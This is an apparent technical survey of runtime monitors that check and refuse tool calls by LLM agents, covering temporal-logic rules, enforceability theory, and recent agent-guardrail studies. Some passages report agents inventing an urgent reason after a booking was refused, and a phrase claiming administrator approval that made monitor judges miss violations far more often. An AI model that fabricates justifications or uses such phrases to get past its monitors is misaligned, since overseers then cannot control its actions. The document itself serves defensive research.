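Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent may delete a server only with a manager's approval. In plain LTL this is G (delete → O approved), where *delete* now covers any server. A manager approves deleting server A. The agent deletes A and then server C, which belongs to another team. The formula is still true, because the approval for A came before both deletions.

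First-order temporal logic adds variables and the symbol ∀, "for every":

G ∀x (delete(x) → O approved(x)).

The trace is now approved(A), delete(A), delete(C). The formula is true at every call when *x* is A, but false at the third call when *x* is C, because nobody approved the deletion of C. Elkoussy and Perez evaluate such formulas this way, by collecting the values that occur in the trace and checking the formula for each one.

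The same precaution also keeps the monitor from blocking permitted actions. One of Anand and colleagues' example manuals forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. If the monitor did not tie each distance to its route, one short route would rule out flights on all the others.

Approvals also go out of date. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. One of their policies accepts a person's consent for only 24 hours. For the servers, such a rule would be:

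G ∀x (delete(x) → O≤24h approved(x)).

If the manager approves the deletion of A at hour 0 and the agent attempts it at hour 30, the formula is false. If the manager renews the approval at hour 29, the formula is true, because the latest approval is one hour old when the agent attempts the deletion.

The six-hour condition on the database plan uses a time limit in the same way, but the limit runs forward in time. In the example run, traffic reached B after four hours, so F≤6h traffic_B is true. Without the time limit, the formula would also be true of a run in which customers waited four days.

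### Keeping a running total

In the example run, the second comparison brings the agent's spending to $102. Suppose the agent then copies all the records again for $70, bringing the total to $172. A third copy would raise the total to $242 and make G (total ≤ 200) false, so the monitor refuses the call before it runs.

Xiao and colleagues handle totals, call counts and similar quantities outside the logic. Each LTL formula on finite traces corresponds to an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one call at a time. The yes-or-no value for the deletion rule works like a small automaton. A running total could take thousands of values, and an automaton would need a state for each, so the monitor stores the total separately and gives the automaton only whether the total is at most 200. If the monitor refuses a call, it subtracts the amount that call added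 to the total.

When several agents share a budget, their combined spending has to be checked against the limit. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of a system with $100,000 to spend, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each amount is within the limit, but together they come to $105,000. If each agent's monitor tracks only that agent's spending, neither monitor reports a problem. Sterling's design has a single "meta-agent" that has access to the whole state, decides on every proposal and is the only part of the system that can change the state.

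### Constraints on the arguments of a call

Some conditions depend on the exact values in a call. In the travel manual used by Anand and colleagues, an employee may fly business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. The formula for a booking is:

class = business → business_allowed,

where *business_allowed* is true if the run so far has established both facts. In their example, the user wants to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent looks up the distance, which is 700 km, so the ban on short flights does not apply. It then tries to book business class. The left side of the formula is true and the right side is false, so the formula is false and the monitor blocks the booking.

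Checking a call like this only requires putting its values into the formula. For harder questions, MENTOR uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a method for checking whether any numbers, text or true-or-false values can satisfy a set of constraints. For the blocked booking, an SMT solver called Z3 looks for a travel class that satisfies all the constraints on this route and finds economy.

The source of the monitor's facts matters. When the booking tool rejected business class, agents without a monitor often made up an urgent reason and tried again. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's original request, so a reason the agent invents in a later call does not change *business_allowed*.

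Constraints can also link a tool call's argument to an earlier result. In one hospital test, agents had to look up a patient's insurance and other details, then pass the results to a registration tool. The benchmark's scorer did not check what they passed on. Anand and colleagues found that 68% of the "successful" runs by the language model Qwen3, and 48% of those by Llama 3.1, contained a registration whose inputs differed from the lookups. A constraint requiring the insurance status in the call to equal the status from the latest lookup would detect this.

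An SMT solver can also find conditions that contradict each other. If one condition limits a tool to five calls and another requires more than seven, no run can satisfy both. Xiao and colleagues check a whole set of conditions for such conflicts before the agent starts, and report the smallest groups that cannot all be satisfied.

### How people misread temporal logic

These formulas are all short, but they are easy to get wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying the problem after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they tested students in a university applied logic course and researchers who had met LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

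| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out an "always". For the billing table, this would mean writing ¬alter_billing instead of G ¬alter_billing. The shorter formula protects the table only during the first call, because a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at that call.

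It is also possible to leave out an "always" inside a formula. The ban on short flights is G (short → G ¬flight), where *short* is true of a lookup that returns less than 500 km. Without the second G, the formula would forbid a flight booking only in the same call as the lookup. A lookup is never a booking, so the rule would have no effect.

An extra "always" causes the opposite problem. Some participants wrote G p U q for "p until q". For the deletion rule, the same mistake gives G ¬delete U match. This formula requires a comparison to pass at some point. Unless one passes at the first call, it also forbids ever deleting A, so the agent could never finish the plan.

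Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 confused "until" with "weak until" when explaining formulas. Suppose the agent finds that the copy on B is damaged, leaves A alone and stops. This run satisfies ¬delete W match, but not ¬delete U match, because U requires a match and no comparison passed. If someone meant the weak version but wrote the strong one, the monitor would report a violation even though the agent behaved well.

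Other participants thought that "p until q" requires p to become false as soon as q is true. On that reading, the deletion rule would require the agent to delete A as soon as a comparison passed.

Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that a blue light is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on, and 18 answers in the 2021 student survey fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. The students also worked without the software they normally used to test what their formulas meant, and might have done better with it.

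### Letting language models write the formulas

Company rules fill long manuals, and few of their writers know temporal logic. In MENTOR, three language-model agents translate a manual once, and the resulting monitor works for every task the manual covers. The translator reads the manual and the tool descriptions and writes formulas. The evaluator reads the manual and writes test traces, labeling each by whether it follows the rules. An ordinary program then checks every trace against the formulas and lists those where its verdict differs from the label.

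The translator either corrects the formulas or contests the label with an argument based on the manual, and the evaluator considers that argument. An orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements. The process ends when the formulas agree with all the labels, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The choice of model can make a large difference. In one test, Anand and colleagues had different models translate a manual for IT operations, such as installing software after a security scan. They then gave the resulting monitors to three small agents. The figures are the percentage of 47 tasks that the agent completed correctly in all three attempts:

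| Model that wrote the formulas | Llama 3.1 agent | Qwen3 agent | Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 47 | 68 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8 | 11 | 34 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9 | 34 | 68 |

On a manual for an online shop, the differences between the translating models were mostly smaller and their ranking changed. With formulas from gpt-5.5, the Llama agent succeeded in all three attempts on only 9% of the shop tasks, compared with 28% with formulas from Claude Opus 5. A model that translates one manual well may therefore do worse on another.

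The monitor also needs a language model during the run, because some tools return ordinary prose. This "labeller" turns each answer into a value that the formulas can use, such as "at least 500 km". If the labeller assigns the wrong values, a correct formula gives the wrong verdict. In one domain, agents completed about 80% of tasks in all three attempts when gpt-4.1 did the labelling, and less than 10% when small open models did it without extra training.

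### Rules from examples

In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) use a simpler language, in which a rule consists of an event, a test and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule might test whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user. Handwritten rules performed well in their experiments. They also used o1, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, to write rules from descriptions of the risks, sometimes with example cases.

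| Kind of agent | Rules | Example cases given to o1 | Result on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 75 | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Does household tasks as a robot | 10 | 25 | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Drives a car | 6 | None | Prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules flagged. The household rules therefore gave few false alarms but missed nearly three in ten dangerous actions.

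Some of o1's rules were too close to its examples. A rule against deleting important configuration files listed the files o1 had seen and missed similar ones. Others were too broad. For example, o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a houseplant. A driving rule limited speed in fog or rain to 30 km/h, but only in the fast lane.

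MENTOR's loop is meant to find such mistakes through testing, but it did not consistently produce better AgentSpec rules than a model that only sees examples. Anand and colleagues tried both methods with Claude Opus 5, on four manuals and with four agents each. The loop gave better results in six of the 16 combinations, worse results in seven, and tied in three. MENTOR's own formulas beat both sets of AgentSpec rules in 13 combinations, but its monitor also suggests what the agent should do next, so the gain does not come from the translation alone.

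### Why agreement with the tests is not proof

Anand and colleagues state that their loop provides some evidence for the formulas but does not prove that they capture the manual. The two versions of the deletion rule illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the manual contains the full rule, the translator writes the short formula and the evaluator produces the first four traces in this table:

| Test trace | Short formula: G (delete → O match) | Full formula |
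|---|---|---|
| Copy, successful comparison, delete | True | True |
| Copy, delete | False | False |
| Copy, failed comparison, delete | False | False |
| Copy, successful comparison, redirect traffic | True | True |
| Copy, successful comparison, correct addresses, delete | True | False |

The short formula gives the right verdict on the first four traces, so the loop ends and the company gets a monitor that would allow the deletion in the last row. More tests make this less likely, but the evaluator writes only some of the unlimited number of traces that a manual allows. The evaluator may also misunderstand a sentence in the same way as the translator, and then the tests will not catch the mistake.

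Proving that a monitor enforces its invariants does not ensure that the invariants are well specified. Sterling proved that the meta-agent preserves every invariant whatever the other agents propose, but notes that the system will also enforce a badly specified invariant.

Xiao and colleagues add a human check. Their language model fills in formulas from a fixed list of propositions, such as "the agent calls this tool" or "this argument matches this pattern", and the system translates each formula back into English for a person to review. This fits Greenman and colleagues' finding that people made more mistakes writing formulas than explaining them. The review still depends on the wording, since "The agent may delete A only after a successful comparison" could describe either version of the deletion rule. A reviewer would learn more from seeing the last trace in the table and being asked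 whether the deletion should go ahead.

Other designs avoid translating conditions into logical formulas. In *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), a language model derives constraints from the task before the run, each with a single condition. At every step, the system selects the constraints that seem relevant and checks the step's output against them, using a running summary of the earlier steps. Checking a condition on the history, such as the deletion rule, therefore depends on whether the summary mentions the relevant write. If a step keeps failing its checks, RunAgent eventually accepts a direct answer from the language model so that it can finish the plan.

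### How many requirements simple checks can cover

Many requirements don't need temporal logic. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to verify, and in two of those the rules applied only to single tasks.

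Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of rules in detail. Two came from τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records. It had no safety rules, so they had language models write some, partly through an automated analysis of possible hazards. They left out sentences that only gave information or that no agent could act on, and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

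| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Enforceable ones that need only a check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 47% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The most common mechanism was a check on the tool call, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Other requirements needed a fixed format for the agent's output, a confirmation prompt that the program rather than the model shows to the user, or a prewritten reply. These simple mechanisms covered 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five, all from MedAgentBench, needed temporal logic or a way of tracking where information goes. Even these were simple. For example, blocking all other tools until the user has logged in takes a single "weak until" operator.

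Temporal logic may matter more for plans than these figures suggest. A rule against cancelling a flight that has already departed depends on the past, but a monitor can check it with one lookup in the airline's database. No database records whether the comparison of A and B is still valid, so the monitor has to work that out from the trace. The figures also rest on the researchers' own judgements of only three sets of rules, one of them written by language models.

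Hong and colleagues tested the simple checks by running agents with and without them. The agents had the full rules in their instructions in both cases. The table shows how often the agents broke an enforceable rule without the checks, and how often they completed the task at the first attempt.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
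|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, there were no violations, because the program refused every call that broke one of these rules. The agents also completed more tasks, though the gains on τ²-Bench were too small to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining the refusal lets the agent try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

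The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned the agent's manner, such as staying neutral with patients. Others forbade the agent to make things up. A third group set the order of a conversation where tool calls don't mark each stage, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, needed common sense.

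Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it would keep the tools blocked for a customer who asks for compensation in other words, such as "I'd like some money back for the delay".

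## Which conditions a monitor can enforce

A condition can have an exact meaning and still be impossible for a monitor to enforce. "Traffic eventually reaches B" can be written as a one-line formula, but a monitor cannot make it true by refusing a call.

Enforcing a condition involves more than detecting violations. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two requirements for enforcement. A monitor is sound if every run it lets through satisfies the condition, and transparent if it does not interfere with runs that would have satisfied the condition without it. A monitor that blocks every call is sound for the ban on altering the billing table, but it is not transparent, because it also blocks agents that never access the table.

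### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if the next step would violate a condition. Firewalls and the access controls of operating systems work this way. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements that something bad never happens. The argument has three steps:

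1. The monitor has a record of one run, the current one. The condition must therefore give a verdict on each run by itself, without reference to other runs that might have happened.
2. The monitor has no record of the future. If the run so far violates the condition, the monitor must stop it there, because the run might end at that point. A violation must therefore be impossible to repair later, or the monitor would stop runs that were going to turn out well.
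3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. Every violating run must therefore break the condition at some definite point.

Together, these requirements define a safety property. If a run σ violates the condition P, then for some number *i*, every run that begins with the first *i* steps of σ also violates P. The rule about deleting server A fits this definition. If the agent deletes A without a valid comparison, it violates the rule at that call, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation.

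Schneider also described an automaton for enforcing such conditions, the security automaton. A table gives its next state for each event, and if the table has no entry for an event, the monitor stops the run. For the deletion rule, two states are enough:

| Current state | Comparison passes | Write to A or B | Delete A | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Verified | Unverified | No entry: stop | Unverified |
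| Verified | Verified | Unverified | Verified | Verified |

The two states correspond to the "no" and "yes" that the monitor in the example keeps. After the agent corrects the 12 addresses, the automaton is in the unverified state, which has no entry for the attempt to delete A. Schneider's monitor would end the run there, whereas the monitor in the example refuses the call and lets the agent continue. Schneider thought this difference did not matter for which conditions a monitor can enforce.

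Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the same pattern in AI agents, where reading a database is harmless but then emailing someone outside the company may leak data. A two-state automaton can express such a rule, but ordinary access control cannot, because it grants or denies each permission regardless of what the agent has already done.

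A monitor can also enforce several conditions at once by running their automata together and stopping when any of them has no entry for an event. But each automaton depends on correct inputs. An agent might delete A through a deletion tool, a shell command or a script it wrote earlier, and the column "Delete A" has to cover all three.

### Results that must eventually happen

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In Ligatti and colleagues' definition, any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies it. For example, if the property is "traffic eventually reaches B", the agent's next call could always be the one that redirects traffic, however long it has spent copying and retrying. The monitor can therefore never stop the run without risking stopping one that would have satisfied the property. If the run ends before traffic reaches B, the violation is certain,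 but there is no call left for the monitor to refuse.

Schneider illustrated the limit with a shop. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. Similarly, once the comparison has passed, a monitor could refuse every call except the one that redirects traffic, and the agent might still do nothing.

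Many conditions combine safety and liveness. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites a theorem that every condition on single traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strong "until" in ¬delete U match forbids deleting A before a comparison passes and also requires that a comparison eventually pass. A monitor that can only stop runs can enforce the ban on deleting, but it cannot make a comparison pass.

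Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Traffic reaches B within six hours" is violated if traffic has not reached B when the six hours end, and later events cannot repair the failure. The drawback for the approver is that a run in which traffic arrives after six hours and ten minutes now counts as a failure even if the delay did no harm. The monitor still cannot prevent the violation, because stopping the agent does not keep the deadline from passing.

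Schneider made this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, because it can stop the program before the program exceeds the limit. For the database, the limit might be 500 calls. If traffic had not reached server B by then, the monitor would end the run. The run would satisfy the condition and waste no more than 500 calls, but customers would still be using server A.

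### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

The six-hour deadline shows that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) worked out exactly which ones. They divide events into controllable events, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and events it can only observe, such as clock ticks, system failures and an administrator's decision to give someone a new role.

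They compare two rules, both of which are safety properties:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the rule about logins. It cannot prevent the failure, but it can count the ticks afterwards and refuse logins until enough time has passed. The monitor cannot enforce the rule about deliveries, because it cannot refuse a tick. A trace with a request followed by three ticks still satisfies that rule, but a fourth tick would break it.

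Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a condition if and only if the condition meets three requirements. Every violation must become irreparable at a controllable event, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a permitted one, and the empty trace must be permitted. Schneider's theorem only showed that some conditions cannot be enforced, but this one also guarantees that a monitor exists for every condition that meets the requirements.

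For the conditions on the database plan, the important question is therefore which event would break each one:

| Condition | Event that breaks it | Can a monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $200 | A paid call, or a charge that arises between calls | Only for calls whose cost is fixed in advance |
| Never alter the billing table | A write to the table | Yes |
| Never delete A without a valid comparison | The deletion | Yes |
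| Record counts are equal after the comparison | The result of the comparison | No, but it can block the next step |
| Traffic reaches B within six hours | The passing of time | No |
| No outside credentials | A call that presents one | Yes |

The monitor can't always enforce the spending limit. If the owner of server B charges by the hour and raises the price during the move, the total can pass $200 while the agent is making no calls. If the price has a known ceiling, the company can require the agent to keep enough money in reserve and have the monitor refuse any call that would use up the reserve. This stricter condition guarantees the original one, but it also blocks some runs that would have stayed under $200.

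The same approach works for other events outside the monitor's control. A monitor cannot prevent a disk fault on B, but it can block the agent from deleting A for an hour after the fault.

A program can test in advance whether a condition is enforceable. Basin and colleagues showed this for conditions written as finite automata or in temporal logic, including versions with time limits, although the test can be very slow for long formulas. If the condition is enforceable, the program can also build the enforcement mechanism from it.

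Whether an event is controllable depends partly on how engineers build the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies such monitors to European data protection law, gives the example of a program that requests the monitor's permission before it processes any item of personal data, so the monitor can prevent the processing. In the database move, other company programs can also write to server A. The monitor detects direct writes only after they happen, but if the programs have to request permission first, it can refuse writes between the comparison and the deletion.

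### Holding calls back and adding new ones

The simplest response a monitor can make is to stop the run. Ligatti and colleagues analysed a more powerful design, the edit automaton, which can also suppress actions or insert its own. It can hold an action back while reporting success to the program, then carry the action out later if the run turns out to be acceptable.

Suppose the company requires the agent to follow every correction on server A with the same correction on B. This is a liveness property, because the agent can always still make the missing correction. A monitor that can only stop runs cannot enforce it. If it lets the correction on A through and the agent then stops, the servers differ for good. An edit automaton can enforce it:

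| Agent's call | What the monitor does | State of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct address 1 on A | Holds the call and reports success | Both have the old address |
| Correct address 1 on B | Carries out both corrections | Both have the new address |
| Correct address 2 on A | Holds the call and reports success | Both have the old address |
| None; the agent stops | Nothing | Both still have the old address |

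Databases use the same technique for transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of conditions called renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether any given finite trace is acceptable and that the empty trace is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

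Other conditions are not enforceable. Suppose the agent always starts a new correction on A before it finishes the previous one on B. It eventually completes every correction, but at least one is always unfinished. A monitor that must release calls in their original order would hold them forever.

The technique also requires actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the program to receive a reply, because the recipient never got the email. Delaying a time-sensitive action causes a similar problem, since its effects may be different later. In the database plan, if the monitor held back the copy to B, there would be no copy in B for the comparison.

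A monitor that can insert actions can help enforce deadlines, but older enforcement programs respond only when the system does something. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents EnfGuard, a "proactive" tool that can issue commands at any time. It accepts conditions in metric first-order temporal logic, with additions such as totals, and it enforced realistic policies in six sets of tests.

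With such a tool, the company could have the monitor itself redirect traffic to B after five hours and 50 minutes. This would make the six-hour condition enforceable as long as the comparison had passed by then. If it had not, the monitor could only miss the deadline or send customers to an unverified copy, so the company would need to decide in advance which condition takes priority.

### Conditions that compare several runs

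Some requirements concern more than one run, so even a complete trace of one run is not enough to check them. Clarkson and Schneider call these requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty specifies which sets of traces are acceptable, rather than which individual traces, where each set contains all the traces a system could produce. One of their examples is a rule that the mean response time over all runs must be under a second. A run with a two-second delay may be fine if most other runs are fast, but its trace contains no information about them.

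Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give an example with an AI agent. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which slots are free. The assistant can also read why the other slots are busy, but that information must not influence what it offers. Two runs might look like this:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | Tuesday and Thursday | Tuesday and Thursday |
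| Reason Monday is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | Tuesday | Thursday |

Each run is acceptable by itself because the assistant offers a slot that is free. But if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who is offered Thursday can infer something about the interview. The rule is that two runs with the same request and the same free slots must produce the same offer.

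Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that sees only one run at a time cannot detect such a violation without false alarms. Any run agrees with itself, so each run satisfies the rule when checked alone. A monitor that never flags an acceptable run therefore cannot flag any run. A more capable monitor would not help, because the information it needs is in a different run. A cautious monitor could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but it would also block assistants that ignore those reasons.

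Testers can compare runs by giving the assistant two calendars that differ only in the reasons. But language models choose partly at random, so an assistant might offer Tuesday in one run and Thursday in the next even if nothing leaked. The testers therefore need many runs with each calendar, and their answer is statistical.

In one experiment, nine language models monitored an artificial example of such a violation. They approved nearly every action when judging the actions separately, but flagged the violation when given both runs together. None of the six monitoring systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

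### What changes when calls are irreversible

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents that use tools. Ray's monitor, called a gate, can allow, block or replace each tool call before it runs, but it cannot undo a call that has already run. Ray first assumes that the gate has correct answers to every factual question its rules raise, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. Under that assumption, a gate can soundly and transparently enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can track. The memory consists of a finite set of states, some stored values and some counters.

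This makes gates weaker than edit automata. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent confirms. A gate must allow or block the payment before any confirmation exists. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the agent would have confirmed. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a different action would alter those acceptable runs, and an equivalent payment would still need a confirmation.

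Reversing the order of the steps often makes a condition enforceable. A gate cannot enforce "After deleting A, eventually confirm that customers can reach their records on B", but it can enforce the safety property "Do not delete A until a check has confirmed that customers can reach their records on B".

Substitution can make a refusal less disruptive to the user, though it does not let a monitor enforce any additional conditions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that looks for a small change to the agent's call that preserves the user's intent, then proves that the changed call follows the rules.

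Ray's theorem also assumes that a blocked call has no outside effect. This is reasonable for a payment or a deletion, but less so when delay does damage. If server B fails after the redirection, blocking the call that sends traffic back to A would prolong the outage, and the theorem does not account for that harm.

### Rules about unlimited amounts of data

There is no fixed limit on how many different names, amounts and addresses can appear in agents' calls. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate must keep a separate total for every recipient, and new recipients can appear at any time. Enforcing such a rule still takes little computation, because each call changes only one total.

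Analysing rules in advance can be much harder. A company may want to know whether a rule could ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer this for all rules that use two counters, if the counters can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that answered this would also solve the halting problem.

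An algorithm can answer the question for a restricted class of rules. In this class, counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a call for one recipient affects only that recipient's counters. The class includes spending caps, a requirement to log in before accessing data, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The $200 limit belongs to the class unless refunds can reduce the total, and a gate can still enforce the limit in that case.

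### Judgements that can be wrong

Some rules depend on questions that no program can answer with certainty. Another of Ray's examples forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A judge, typically a language model, scores each call for personal information, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. The gate will block many harmless calls if the threshold is low and miss many violations if it is high.

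Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, to identify the lowest rate of false blocks that a gate can achieve for any given rate of misses. No other rule or combination of judges can get below that rate unless the gate receives more information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

Ray also gives a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the risk of an unsafe run below a chosen level. The gate's designers collect examples of violations and set the threshold so that the judge misses very few of them. To keep the risk below 5% over a run of 100 calls, they divide the 5% among the calls, which allows a miss rate of 0.05% per violation. Because the next violation could be harder to spot than all the examples, this target requires at least 1,999 examples even if the judge catches every one. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division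 by 100, but the designers then need complete runs that resemble future ones.

If there are too few examples of violations, the only threshold that meets the target miss rate is one that blocks everything. This happened when Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary tasks and 35 malicious instructions, using half of the data at a time to set the threshold. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. That target requires at least 19 violations, and half of 35 is 17 or 18, so the result reflects the sample size, not the quality of the judges. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

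The guarantee depends on future violations resembling the examples, and an attacker can craft violations that don't. Ray edited the text that the judges read to include a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval. This raised the miss rate at a fixed threshold by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η per call, the bound on the risk over H calls grows from δ to δ + Hη. With a target δ of 5%, ten calls and an η of two percentage points, the bound becomes 25%.

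Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Ray proved that two agents can behave identically without a gate and still differ in how often a gate must intervene to keep them safe. After a block, one agent stops, while the other tries something else that the gate must also assess. The two agents look the same in recordings of unmonitored runs, so designers have to test the agent with the gate in place.

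Ray did this with a small open model as the agent and small models as the judges in the two gates. Each setting had 949 runs that contained planted malicious instructions.

| Setting | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient gate | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict gate | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. The lenient gate's improvement was too small to rule out chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those 22 as evidence that the gate's refusals led the agent to take actions it otherwise would not have taken.

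## Checking each tool call before it runs

A monitor that can refuse calls repeats the same seven steps for each one:

1. Software around the agent intercepts the proposed call and holds it.
2. The monitor adds the call to a provisional copy of the trace and leaves the result blank.
3. It evaluates the conditions on this longer trace.
4. If the call would break a condition, the monitor refuses it and gives the agent a reason. Otherwise it allows the call.
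5. The tool runs the call.
6. The monitor compares the result with what the tool is supposed to do.
7. It adds the call and its result to the real trace and updates its totals and other stored values.

After a refusal, the monitor skips the last three steps and discards the provisional trace. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) expresses this with a function Δ that predicts the next state from the current state sₖ and the proposed call tₖ. If the policy rejects Δ(sₖ, tₖ), the recorded state stays the same (sₖ₊₁ = sₖ).

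### Deleting server A, refused and allowed

In the example run, the agent tries to delete server A soon after correcting 12 addresses. The monitor blocks the call. The agent then spends $5 comparing the servers again and repeats the deletion call.

| Step | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | $97 spent; comparison out of date | $102 spent; comparison valid |
| Provisional trace ends with | Correct addresses, delete A | Correct addresses, compare, delete A |
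| Conditions | Deletion rule broken; the others hold | All hold |
| Decision | Refuse | Allow |
| Run | – | The tool deletes A |
| Check of the result | – | A no longer exists |
| Stored values afterwards | Unchanged | $102 spent; A is gone |

The two deletion calls are identical, and only the stored values differ. The monitor must therefore finish the loop for one call before deciding on any call that depends on it. If an agent sends an address correction and the deletion together, and the monitor checks both against the state in which the comparison is valid, it will allow both.

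The stored values can be much shorter than the trace. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a shop's monitor stores three facts: the customer has logged in, order 4821 exists, and the customer has not sent the goods back. It also stores one obligation, to confirm that the goods have arrived before issuing a refund. When the agent proposes a $127 refund, the monitor can refuse it using only these four entries.

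Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is an open standard for this kind of interception. It defines eight points at which software can consult a policy, including just before and just after a tool call, and four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. Checks fail closed, so an error in the policy program does not let the call through. But each check is independent of earlier ones, so the software that runs the agent has to supply the history. For the deletion rule, that software would need to track whether the comparison is still valid.

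### AgentSpec's rules and tests

AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, connects to an agent at three points: before an action, after the agent receives a result, and when the agent finishes. In its event, test and response form, a deletion rule for the database could look like this:

```
rule @delete_needs_valid_comparison
trigger
    DeleteServer
check
    !comparison_valid
enforce
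    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The response follows only if every test under "check" is true. Here the response is "stop", which ends the run. A rule can instead ask the user, run a prepared action such as a new comparison, or send the violation to the language model so that it plans something else.

Each test is an ordinary Python function that can read the user's request and the run so far. AgentSpec does not track whether the comparison is still valid, so *comparison_valid* has to search the earlier calls for a successful comparison and any write after it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), which compared AgentSpec with other monitors, notes that AgentSpec restricts matching actions but does not record their observed effects as obligations.

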